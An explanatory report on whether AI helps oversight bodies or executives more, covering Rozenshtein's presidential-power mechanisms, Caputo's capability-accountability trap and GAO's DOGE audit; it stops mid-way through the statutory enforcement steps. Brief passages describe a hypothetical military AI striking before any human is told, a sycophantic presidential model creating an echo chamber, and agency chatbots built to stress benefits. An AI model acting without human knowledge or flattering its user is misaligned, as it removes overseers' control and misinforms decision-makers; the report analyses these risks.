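# Conditions under which AI strengthens oversight bodies more than executives

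## What would it mean for overseers to gain more from AI than executives?

Government oversight means checking what a country's executive does. The executive, made up of the president or cabinet and the ministries and agencies under them, carries out law and policy. Auditors, legislatures, courts and the press do most of the checking. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress and their staff, defines legislative oversight broadly as the review, monitoring and supervision of agencies, programmes and how policy works in practice.

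Overseers and executives are both adopting artificial intelligence, much of it language models that can read, sort and draft text quickly. An overseer can gain a lot from these tools and still become less able to check the executive, because the executive has them too. Whether that happens depends on each overseer's powers and on which parts of its work benefit from faster reading.

### Four overseers and their powers

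Auditors obtain records and report on them. Most countries have a highest public auditor, called a supreme audit institution. In the UK this is the National Audit Office, and in the US it is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of the legislative branch. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the office had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff that year, issued 671 reports and other products, and made 1,833 new recommendations. Agencies do not have to follow these recommendations. US agencies also have inspectors general, who audit and investigate an agency from within and report to both its head and Congress.

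Legislatures have stronger tools. They can change the law, grant or withhold money, and summon officials to answer questions. Congress can also impeach officials, but this rarely ends in conviction. The Congressional Research Service counts eight Senate convictions, all of judges.

A legislature's power over the executive's decisions varies with the constitution. The Council of State Governments' *Legislative Oversight of the Executive Branch* reports that legislatures in 41 US states have some power to review agencies' rules. In over half of those states, the legislature or a committee can veto or suspend a rule. Congress relied on similar vetoes for many years. The Supreme Court found them unconstitutional in 1983, but the political scientist Mathew McCubbins notes in *Abdication or Delegation?* that Congress went on using them.

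Courts can annul a decision or order an agency to act, but only once someone brings a case. US judges work mainly from the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons the agency based its decision on. Journalists can't compel anyone, but what they publish can prompt voters, legislators or prosecutors to use their own powers.

### Five steps

Oversight takes five steps, whatever the overseer's powers. The overseer must notice that the executive has done something worth examining, obtain the evidence, understand it, judge whether the action was lawful and sensible, and secure a response.

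The 2014 scandal over waiting times at American veterans' hospitals, an example used by the Congressional Research Service, shows several institutions sharing these steps. CNN and other outlets reported long waits and the deaths of veterans on waiting lists. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed deaths, waiting times and scheduling at the department's Phoenix hospitals. Congress investigated and passed a law. It might not have investigated without the reporting, which could not have produced a law on its own. A better tool in the newsroom would have helped only to the extent that the inspector general and Congress were able and willing to act on the reporting.

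AI directly speeds up noticing and understanding. As of March 2026, GAO listed ten AI uses of its own, five of them in operation. One tool searches findings from audits of organisations that spend federal money and predicts where the risks lie. Others group public comments by theme or extract data from PDFs into tables. GAO requires human review of AI output that informs its audit work, so some of the time saved is spent on checking. None of the listed uses obtains records that an agency is withholding or makes an agency change its conduct. The closest is an early prototype that matches GAO's recommendations to later legislation, which would help GAO count responses but not bring them about.

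Obtaining evidence depends on the law and on the executive's willingness to provide it. Agencies answer many congressional requests voluntarily, in whole or in part. When they refuse, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, but the Congressional Research Service warns that a subpoena is only as effective as its enforcement. If an official defies the subpoena, Congress can refer the refusal for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department, which is part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute. Even if the official is convicted, Congress may not get the documents. Congress can also ask a court to declare that the official must comply. A language model might help a committee draft a more precise request, but the official could still refuse it.

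Getting a response similarly depends on politics. Congress called GAO's senior executives to testify 46 times in fiscal year 2025, down from 72 in 2022 and below the target of 90. GAO attributes the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings. Its own output barely changed, at 671 products compared with a five-year average of 679.

Judging is harder to classify. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) sorts agency decisions by how much expertise and discretion they involve. A disability claim depends on fairly definite criteria, and software can look for inconsistencies across thousands of similar cases. An air-quality standard draws on a large body of science, and a model can identify the assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on, without settling whether they are right. When a decision involves a trade-off between, say, privacy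 and security, a model can set out who would gain and lose, but someone with democratic authority must make the choice.

### Why the executive knows more

Legislatures hand tasks to agencies because they cannot do everything themselves and specialists do many things better. Political scientists call this a principal–agent relationship, in which a principal (the legislature) relies on an agent (the agency) who knows more about the job, much as a patient relies on a doctor. McCubbins argues that the principal loses out when the agent can act without asking first, has different interests from the principal, and faces no effective check from the principal.

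Agencies have a large advantage because they can act first. They make a great many decisions, and a legislature that dislikes one has to find the time and the votes to reverse it. In the US that normally takes both chambers and the president, so an agency may be safe if it keeps just one of the three on its side. In a parliamentary system the cabinet usually commands a majority in the legislature, so deadlock is less of a problem, but the members with the votes to overrule a minister often don't want to.

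Agencies' expertise adds to their advantage over overseers. In the Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case involving technical questions of air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo, who quotes the remark, notes that agencies also control most of the production of the records that overseers rely on. Those records can be enormous. A recent revision that changed one number in the US standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

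Scholars disagree about how badly this disadvantages legislatures. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects officials to use their expertise to mislead, and so treats delegation as abdication. Another camp points to how much oversight legislatures carry out and assumes that it keeps the problem in check. McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators get plenty of information from staff, interest groups and citizens, but have difficulty telling whether it is accurate.

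If McCubbins is right, faster reading solves less of the problem than Caputo hopes. A model can process a 200-page preamble in seconds, but the preamble is still the agency's own account. The overseer can test that account only where it has other information to compare it with.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers have never tried to look at everything. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight, and political scientists still use their distinction. In "police patrol" oversight, a legislature examines a sample of agencies' activities on its own initiative, as in annual budget hearings, hoping to find violations and discourage others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. The legislature then responds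 to complaints, as Congress did in the veterans' hospitals case.

McCubbins lists three good reasons for legislators to prefer alarms: they spend little time looking for trouble, the trouble that reaches them is sure to matter to voters, and they can take credit for fixing it. A patrol may take weeks and find a problem that no constituent cares about. Legislators can therefore wait for alarms and still do serious oversight, and hearings alone are a poor guide to how much they do. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023), an exploratory study, suggests that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

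AI most obviously changes how much work patrols take. Caputo argues that if staff could question a whole rulemaking file in plain language, Congress would depend less on alarms. That is plausible for part of the job. Patrols consist of reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Language models greatly reduce the work of reading, but they do little to help staff visit a hospital or fit a hearing into a committee's crowded timetable.

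AI can also make alarms more or less useful to overseers. A patients' group can use a language model to follow proposals it would once have missed. But anyone can use one to produce complaints in bulk, and Caputo reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding some public consultations. More alarms help an overseer only if it can tell which ones are real.

### Relative gain

An overseer's relative gain is the change in its ability to check the executive after both have adopted AI. This differs from its gain in productivity, and one can be positive while the other is negative.

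In a hypothetical case, a ministry awards 10,000 grants a year and an auditor reviews 1,000 of them, or 10%. The auditor adopts AI and triples its reviews to 3,000. Over the same period, the ministry uses AI to process applications and awards 60,000 grants, so the auditor now reviews only 5%. The auditor can truthfully report that its output has tripled, but the chance that it will review any given grant has halved, and the number of unreviewed grants has risen from 9,000 to 57,000.

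The auditor was still right to adopt the tools, because without them it would have reviewed fewer than 2% of the grants. If the ministry had only doubled its awards, to 20,000, the same tripling of the auditor's output would have raised the share of grants it reviewed to 15%. The auditor's productivity is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from productivity alone who has gained.

Counts of AI projects are also a poor guide to who gains more, because they don't measure how much work the tools do. According to Caputo, US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventory. GAO's list has only ten, but GAO is a single auditor, while the inventory covers much of the executive.

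### How to tell who is gaining

Four measures come closer to the question:

- Review coverage is the share of executive actions that an overseer examines in a given period.
- The delay between an action and its review matters because a late finding may have nothing left to correct. In May 2024 GAO reported that the US Navy had begun building the first of a new class of frigates before finishing the design. Congress had not yet funded the seventh ship, and in March 2025 it cut the programme's request by the cost of one ship, about $1 billion.
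- The share of information requests that the executive meets shows whether the overseer can get hold of evidence at all. A fair count would separate complete answers from partial ones, and prompt answers from late ones.
- The share of findings on which the executive or legislature acts shows whether oversight changes anything.

GAO publishes a version of the last measure. Agencies and Congress had implemented 77% of its past recommendations as of fiscal year 2025, short of its 80% target. The 2024 figure was 70%, but GAO then extended the window from four years to five, which may explain most of the increase. Some recommendations take longer than five years. In 2016 GAO reported that student-loan borrowers were struggling to reach call centres and recommended minimum opening hours, which the Department of Education adopted in October 2024. GAO's table of annual performance measures omits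 review coverage and information requests met, the two figures that would be most useful for judging its position relative to the executive.

Any of the four measures can be misleading on its own. An auditor can raise its implementation rate by recommending only easy changes. If coverage rises while the share of requests met falls, the most likely explanation is that the auditor is reading more of what the executive is willing to show it.

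Which way these measures move is likely to depend on several conditions, including whether overseers have an enforceable legal right to government data. Courts and journalists lack an auditor's access, so they depend on how much they can check from case files and public sources. The resources needed to check a decision, compared with those needed to make it, limit how well any overseer can keep up with the executive. Overseers also need enough money and computing power to use AI tools at all. Where the executive uses AI to do its work, oversight depends heavily on who controls those systems and can give auditors access to them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, may make overseers less dependent on outside suppliers. Governments can also choose whether to build AI systems that routinely report to overseers.

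## Why might AI favour the executive, and why might it not?

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, predicts in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI will concentrate power in the US presidency. Caputo thinks AI could instead help courts, Congress and the public understand a government that has been getting harder to follow since the 1880s. Both write about the United States, and some of their points depend on its constitution.

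### Five ways a president could gain

Rozenshtein argues that presidents have broad legal powers but too few people and too little time to use them fully. He thinks AI removes much of that limit, and that the tools available now or within a few years are enough to do this. He describes five mechanisms.

Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. In a crisis, presidents can act on their own constitutional authority or under emergency statutes, and courts usually defer to them. Franklin Roosevelt used one such statute to close every bank in the country in March 1933. Rozenshtein says these powers did limited harm because emergencies were rare and came to an end. He expects AI to make the threat permanent by making it easy for hostile states to find weaknesses in power grids and financial systems. A president might respond to one attack with new surveillance of network traffic and leave it running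 afterwards. But by his own count, more than 40 national emergencies were already in force when he spoke, so emergencies had stopped being temporary well before AI.

The second mechanism is near-total enforcement. No agency can pursue every breach, so officials choose which ones to pursue. The Supreme Court presumes that courts should not review an agency's decision to leave a breach alone, because agencies have limited resources. That reason weakens if software can find every visa overstay and prepare a case against each person. A president could then enforce everything, and might claim a constitutional duty to do so. Punishment would increase without any new law, because Congress set penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases.

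*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives a small example of stricter enforcement. Tesla's driving software had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Police often overlook this in people, but the US road-safety regulator did not overlook it in software, and a recall followed in 2022. The paper adds that strict enforcement can expose badly written laws and push legislators to fix them. It also cites a field study that counts against Rozenshtein. A model flagged firms as fake and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no process for acting on the results.

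Rozenshtein's third concern is information. The US constitution's free-speech clause does not restrict what the government itself says, so the main limit on official messaging has been its cost. He imagines a White House that responds to a scandal by sending different messages to different voters, pressing online platforms to demote coverage of congressional hearings, and drowning out everyone else. As a precedent, he cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and generates tailored replies. This would weaken overseers, who often need public pressure to get a response from the executive. But platforms would have to agree to demote the coverage, and a president can't secure that just by publishing more.

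Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe AI in national security. Even the designers of these systems can't fully explain them, and the programmes that use them are classified, so overseers struggle to see the systems and would struggle to understand them if they could. Speed makes oversight even harder. In his hypothetical, a military system detects a foreign probe of the electricity grid and disables the other country's air defences within about three minutes, before any officer hears of it.

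The last mechanism concerns control within the executive. Supporters of "unitary executive" theory hold that the president must control all executive power. In June 2026 the Supreme Court went a long way towards this in *Trump v. Slaughter*. As Caputo recounts, the ruling ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal, except at the Federal Reserve. But being able to dismiss agency heads doesn't let a president see what nearly three million employees are doing.

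Rozenshtein thinks a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", could solve that problem. The White House would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to check their memos and decisions against it. Presidents have time for perhaps 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential position on wetlands permits or organic food labels. Staff would keep it accurate by regularly showing the president a sample of its decisions. This would strengthen the other mechanisms too, since every agency could carry out an emergency order at once.

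### Orders down or information up

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. He cited a US attack on a suspected drug-smuggling boat, in which a commander ordered a second strike that President Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, and said AI would add least in prominent cases like this, where the president's aides already know roughly what he wants.

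Rozenshtein then narrowed his claim to say that the model only has to reflect the president's wishes better than the present system does, mainly in decisions that no political appointee is watching. He guesses that about 99% of what the executive does, by volume, is deciding individual cases such as benefits claims and import fees. Even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal, he said. This narrower claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require predicting what a president would do in a crisis.

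Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn from arguing with one another and bring in facts that the president doesn't know. Rozenshtein replied that whether the executive needs this kind of deliberation is an empirical question.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks a president would gain more from using AI to collect information than from using it to send out preferences. He proposes a single model in the Oval Office. Specialised AI agents, perhaps one for each major department, would draw on classified and unclassified data and report through one interface. His example is the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. If such a model worked, it would widen the gap between what the executive knows and what its overseers know.

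DiNapoli calls the model inevitable, but much of his evidence comes from business. In one survey he cites, 44% of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI insights, which is a weak guide to how presidents will behave. He also warns that an AI model inclined to flatter its user could create an echo chamber, which might leave the president worse informed.

Most current restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president, but other limits would still apply. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches restricts what data the model could use. Presidents can't delegate certain duties, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. The Presidential Records Act may require the White House to keep some of the prompts and outputs, and Congress could make preserving them a condition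 of funding the model. Those logs could show in unusual detail how a president reached a decision. DiNapoli expects disputes over executive privilege, a president's claim to keep advice confidential, so overseers might wait a long time to read the logs.

### Is AI easier to centralise than people?

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, offer the more general hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive unless policymakers take specific steps to prevent it.

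The main argument that AI might favour the executive is that data centres and model weights are easier to control from one place than a large skilled workforce. Civil servants have their own values and legal protections and sometimes resist a president's orders, whereas AI agents would obey by default and would not leak. The executive is also more unified than Congress, whose members tend to act for their party rather than for Congress as an institution. Because the executive has more responsibilities than the other branches, it has more opportunities to use AI. It could also act too quickly for courts to intervene, leaving injured people to seek compensation later.

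Each part of this argument has limits. Private companies own most of the leading models and the data centres that run them, so the executive gains only from what it can buy, build or take over. Disunity is a problem for Congress, but much less so for an audit office with a single head or a parliament where the cabinet has a majority. Having more tasks to automate helps the executive only once agencies have automated them.

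O'Keefe and colleagues suggest "differential acceleration", which means speeding up the use of AI in the other branches, especially the courts, to offset the executive's advantage. They propose this as a research topic and don't recommend specific tools. They ask what would help judges without compromising other judicial values, whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft laws quickly enough to stop an abuse, and whether it could help citizens enforce their rights. They also ask whether courts would still have reason to defer to agencies if AI gave judges comparable expertise. If not, AI could lead judges to review agency decisions more closely as well as more quickly.

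In his lecture, Rozenshtein proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science. He would also add AI expertise at the Congressional Research Service, give courts technical training and access to independent experts, and create an inspector general for AI with clearance to examine classified systems. Some of his other ideas, such as ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed, would limit the president directly, and he admits that a president could veto them.

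Relative gains in speed also matter here. If a court decides cases in half the time but agencies act in a tenth of the time, more of the agencies' actions will be over before the court rules.

### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo's case begins with a problem much older than AI. Governments hired experts and adopted complicated methods to deal with railways, mass unemployment or air pollution. This made them more capable, meaning better able to process information, coordinate and act on the scale required. It also made them harder to hold accountable, which for Caputo covers both democratic control and keeping officials within the law. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap", in which governments can become more capable only by becoming less accountable, and vice versa.

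The two conflict because of what Caputo calls scrutability, or how easily outsiders can understand what the government is doing. People can't properly review or challenge a decision they don't understand. Scrutability alone doesn't provide accountability, though, since people can understand a decision and still be unable to change it.

Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. An AI proxy for the president might make responsibility clearer, because voters would know whom to blame. The Supreme Court majority defended presidential control on similar grounds in *Slaughter*. But voters can know that the president is responsible for a pollution limit without knowing whether the science behind it is sound. Caputo also doubts that the public can keep track of everything done in one person's name.

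### From railways to the internet

Caputo traces the trap through three periods of American history. Between 1850 and 1890 the railway network grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles, and the telegraph helped turn local markets into national ones. Courts and state legislatures couldn't work out what a fair freight rate was. Massachusetts set up a commission of specialists in 1869, other states followed, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. These experts used the railways' own tools, including statistics, standardised accounts and the telegraph. Judges couldn't easily tell whether a rate was right, so by 1913 they were asking instead whether the commission had enough evidence on record and had followed a fair procedure.

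The same thing happened during the New Deal of the 1930s. The Social Security Administration used punch-card machines to register 26 million workers in four months. Agricultural officials set crop quotas with statistical models that no single farmer could easily challenge. In 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which set standard procedures for agencies and made court review the norm.

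Computers had mixed effects on oversight. From the 1960s, environmental laws required agencies to predict how pollution would spread and whom it would harm, which they did with computer models. An agency could file a model's settings and results for others to audit, so in one sense its reasoning was more open than before. But few judges or legislators could follow the models, and courts increasingly left technical questions to the agencies.

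In all three periods, overseers shifted from asking whether a decision was right to asking whether the agency had followed the proper steps. The number of required steps grew, and companies with good lawyers learned to use them. Caputo calls the resulting delay, cost and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax".

The internet did not follow this pattern. By 2023, 93% of Americans were using it, but agencies had mostly moved existing forms and files online. Caputo mainly blames accumulated procedures. An agency that wants to redesign its work needs many approvals and faces lawsuits from groups that benefit from the current system. Online files made agencies more transparent, but most citizens still lacked the time and expertise to use them.

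This history partly supports Rozenshtein. Railways, punch cards and computers all helped the executive first, and overseers caught up only partly, mostly through changes in the law. However, the gains went largely to expert agencies, some independent of the president. Rozenshtein's favourite precedent is Abraham Lincoln, who could telegraph orders to his generals during the Civil War, though Rozenshtein adds that General George McClellan could ignore them. Officials would find a model that had to approve their work harder to ignore than a telegram.

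Caputo's history covers one country and, as he acknowledges, leaves out much of the politics, so it can show a pattern but can't prove that technology caused it.

### Why AI might be different

Earlier technologies produced more records, but scarce experts still had to interpret them. Caputo thinks AI is different because it can help interpret the records. A model could identify the assumptions behind an agency's claim that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and show a committee's staff how the result changes if, say, the agency places a different value on a life saved or discounts future harms less heavily. It could also alert a legislator that an agency had begun to read a law more broadly, perhaps years before the issue reached a court.

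If this works, agencies can keep using complex methods while outsiders can question them much more easily. Caputo contrasts this with the Supreme Court's recent rulings, which he sees as an attempt to make government understandable by simplifying it, even though that makes it less capable.

AI could also make agencies harder to oversee. When an agency uses a model to make decisions, its reasons may exist only as patterns of activity inside the model that people can't yet interpret. Caputo proposes legal reforms to make agencies document and audit their systems. He also warns that an agency could give the public a chatbot that explains its proposals but is designed to stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks. Overseers would therefore be safer using their own tools than relying on the agency's.

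His case depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what overseers examine. One reason he gives to expect this is that auditors can reuse a well-designed test across many systems and cases. But he accepts that if the cost of auditing rises in step with complexity, his reforms will only add another layer of procedure.

### Slow adoption, shared tools and political will

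Rozenshtein's predictions depend on the executive using AI well, and its record with technology is poor. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the government adopts software slowly and clumsily, and that the best AI systems have yet to transform the executive. The federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, but Caputo notes that GAO still lists buying and managing it as a high-risk area. When unemployment systems crashed during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had to hunt for programmers who knew COBOL, a language from around 1960.

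Federal agencies' slow adoption of AI may be speeding up. Rozenshtein reports that federal uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year, and agencies classed 445 of the AI uses in their 2025 inventory as "high-impact". If adoption stays slow, overseers will have some time to catch up, although many are public bodies with similar rules and old systems too.

Overseers can also buy many of the same commercial models as agencies. This gives them limited help, because most of Rozenshtein's mechanisms work because the executive has more data, can act first and has legal powers that overseers lack, rather than because it has better AI. An auditor with the same model still can't issue an emergency order or examine a file it hasn't received.

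The two sides agree that oversight depends on political will. Caputo concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee agencies if they find oversight burdensome or prefer to blame the agencies for unpopular results. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about technical expertise, saying that Congress and the courts may understand AI and still defer to the executive. He adds that each party wants presidential power when it holds the presidency. If they are right, easier analysis will most help overseers who already want to investigate.

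### The narrow corridor

Rozenshtein worries about an executive that is too strong, but Bullock and colleagues point out that AI could also leave the state too weak. They draw on the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the powers of state and society are balanced. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order or protect people's rights, while a "despotic Leviathan" is one so strong that it crushes individual freedom. The corridor between them is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can upset the balance from outside.

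Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that perform at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A government could use AGI to monitor its citizens closely and leave decisions to very few people. Citizens and companies could use it to hide from the government through intricate financial structures or false identities. If AGI spreads faster outside government than inside it, the state could lose authority and the ability to govern. Bullock and colleagues also suggest, as a speculative possibility, that advanced auditing and real-time data analysis could greatly improve oversight.

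This framework doesn't predict which side AI will favour in a given country, but it does show that overseers can gain power relative to the executive for bad reasons. If a tax agency fails to adopt AI while companies use it to hide profits, an audit office may find the agency easier to check, but the public will be worse off. Courts and auditors are also part of the state, so they could lose authority along with the executive.

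### Which premises could researchers check?

Some of these disagreements are about values or law. Data can't settle how independent civil servants should be, or whether a president's duty to carry out the laws means enforcing all of them. Several other premises are factual.

Rozenshtein's presidential proxy would need to predict a president's wishes better than officials do. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's predictions with those of political appointees on past decisions that a president later approved or reversed. They should include many obscure cases, because he expects the largest effect there. His argument about enforcement implies that penalties will rise when AI detects more violations. Agencies could publish figures on detected violations and penalties, which would show whether the tax department that failed to act on its fake firms was typical. His argument about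 emergencies implies that presidents will declare more emergencies, keep them in force longer, and cite AI-enabled attacks as the reason.

To test O'Keefe and colleagues' argument, researchers would need to know how much staff time AI replaces in agencies, courts and legislatures. They could also measure how often agencies complete an action before a court can hear a challenge to it.

Political will is harder to measure, but a legislature could study it by giving the same AI tools to committee staff from the governing party and the opposition, then comparing how many inquiries each side starts. If only the opposition used the tools much, weak oversight would more likely be due to a lack of will than a lack of capacity.

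Caputo's premise about costs may be the easiest to test. Audit offices could record the hours they spend reviewing each rule or AI system, along with some measure of its complexity, and see over several years which grows faster. They would need to start soon, to record how long the work takes before they rely much on AI.

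## Does a legal right to government data secure the data?

Caputo's hopes for AI depend on overseers having data to analyse. Auditors are better placed than most overseers because they usually have a legal right to obtain records or data from the bodies they examine. GAO's right is broad. Federal agencies must give it the information it requires about their powers, activities, organisation and spending. But when GAO tried, from March 2025 to September 2026, to find out what access one of President Trump's best-known initiatives had to government data, several agencies told it very little.

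### Why AI makes whole datasets worth more

An auditor who reads records by hand gains little from an extra million, because they have time to read only a few hundred and can work from a sample or the most relevant files. Ordinary software has long been able to process whole tables of figures, and language models extend this to scanned invoices, emails and contracts. Once an auditor can process everything an agency holds, each missing record matters more.

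Some patterns almost never show up in a sample. Suppose a department makes a million payments a year and pays 500 invoices twice. An auditor who receives a random 1% of the payments has a one in 10,000 chance of holding both payments for any particular duplicated invoice, and a 95% chance of finding none of the 500 duplicates. With the full ledger, a simple program can find every pair with matching invoice numbers. A language model helps find the others, such as pairs in which the supplier's name is spelled two ways or the second invoice describes the same work differently. Agencies don't usually hand over random samples. If officials choose which files to send, the auditor may see only those that are in order.

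Bulk data is hard to use without documentation. If nobody explains what "status 4" means in a benefits database, a model may misinterpret the code and repeat the mistake across a million rows. Auditors also need logs, the automatic records of who signed in to a system and what they did there, to check officials' accounts of events. When an agency uses AI to make decisions, the logs may be the best record of each decision's inputs and outputs, though examining the model itself raises further problems of control.

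The executive usually holds more data than its overseers, so AI could widen the gap between them even if their models are equally good.

### The DOGE audit

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025. Its stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. Later orders assigned its staff to work on workforce size, deregulation, contracts and grants. DOGE had a central office under the president and teams inside agencies. Members of Congress feared that these teams could disclose or change sensitive data, and asked GAO to investigate.

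GAO's *DOGE* (2026) covers six agencies: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO asked which systems the DOGE teams could use and whether everyone had followed the security rules. The first four agencies reported that the DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, which held personal information and handled work such as contracts, grants, personnel and finance. GAO could not establish how far that access went. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not identify the systems involved.

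Evidence about safeguards was equally incomplete. According to the published summary of GAO's *DOGE*, the consumer bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence that the others had completed the required training. The Department of Education produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The securities regulator showed that one team member had a background check in 2017, but did not confirm that the person had passed. NOAA, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not respond to the questions about safeguards.

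A single document could have settled several of these points. A better model could not have replaced the missing documents, and GAO also lost a great deal of time. It published its findings on 29 September 2026, almost three months after DOGE's temporary central organisation ended. In a separate review of DOGE's staffing, GAO identified 206 people, at least 128 of whom had left their posts in the president's office by the end of January 2026. The president's office did not respond to requests for their training records and financial disclosures.

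### The agencies' reasons

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that NOAA's general counsel argued GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a committee. The DOGE requests came from Democrats on committees chaired by Republicans. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

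The law's wording gives this objection limited support. GAO must evaluate a programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks, so a ranking member's request alone doesn't require an evaluation. However, the same provision has GAO carry out evaluations on its own initiative.

The consumer bureau, the securities regulator and the Department of Education cited pending lawsuits or "the nature of the information". GAO replied that neither reduced its legal right to the information. It said it had routinely obtained the same kind of material from these agencies for earlier cybersecurity audits and had kept it as confidential as the agencies must. The consumer bureau also complained about an "undue burden on its operations". Large data requests take up staff time, but the missing items included training records for individual team members.

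The bureau had been even less forthcoming in an earlier audit of its reorganisation and staff cuts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) quotes GAO's complaint that the bureau provided no information despite having opportunities to do so, saying only that litigation prevented it. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reports that GAO's analysts had to work from court filings, official notices and press releases. GAO could have used a model to search those sources quickly, but they were public, so anyone else with a model could have done the same.

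These cases may not be typical. GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they faced "significant access issues", and its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said some agencies had refused outright. But she also told NOTUS that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work. Nobody can check how many audits have access problems, because GAO doesn't count them.

Obstruction predates this administration. GAO reported in 2024 that the Department of Education under President Biden had regularly delayed giving it information, and members of Congress had to step in. The audit eventually uncovered errors that had led 432,000 fewer people to apply for student aid. The pressure from Congress worked, which suggests that a right of access is more effective when legislators are prepared to back it up.

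### An order from the president

DOGE's access rested on the executive order that created it, which called on agency heads to give DOGE's central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, software and IT systems. GAO had the stronger legal claim because its right of access comes from a statute, which outranks an executive order. But agency heads work for the president, who can dismiss most of them, while GAO can only ask for the data, complain to Congress or sue.

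DOGE also had people inside the agencies, some with accounts on the systems, while GAO requested documents from outside. A team with direct access could run an AI model over whatever records its account could open, but an auditor who has to request each record can't do this, however good the model is.

The order didn't result in access to every system. At the Department of Education, two of the six team members had access to its systems and network, but the department didn't explain how much access they had. At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, GAO found no sign that DOGE staff had used the systems in the period it examined.

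### Two audits that got further

GAO published its audits of the labour board and the Treasury in April 2026. At the board, GAO examined sign-in logs for the DOGE team members' accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The logs were much firmer evidence than a statement from the board would have been.

GAO's review did not resolve the main allegation. A member of the board's IT staff had alleged that DOGE team members arrived in March 2025 and unlawfully accessed its case management systems, but GAO reviewed only a later period. According to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*, GAO chose that period to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. More data would not have resolved the allegation unless GAO had also decided to examine events in March.

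GAO found that the DOGE team at the Treasury was given broad access to information in three payment systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. The Treasury bureau that runs the systems had not fully applied its security and privacy controls, and as a result one team member failed to secure information properly. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others. Although GAO had obtained and understood the evidence, the bureau had implemented none of the recommendations by September 2026.

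### How GAO can enforce its right

GAO's powers to enforce access are in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, usually cited as 31 U.S.C. 716. The procedure has five steps:

1. If an agency doesn't provide a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may send the agency's head a written request. It must give the legal authority for inspecting the record and the reason.
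2. The agency's head has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If GAO still hasn't been able to inspect the record after those 20 days, the Comptroller General may send a formal report to Congress, the president, the attorney general, the agency's head and the director of the White House budget office, officially called the Office of Management and Budget.
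4. The president or the budget director then has 20 days to block a lawsuit by issuing a certificate. It must state that the record could be withheld under the freedom-of-information exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to impair the government's operations substantially. They can't delegate this decision and must give a complete explanation.
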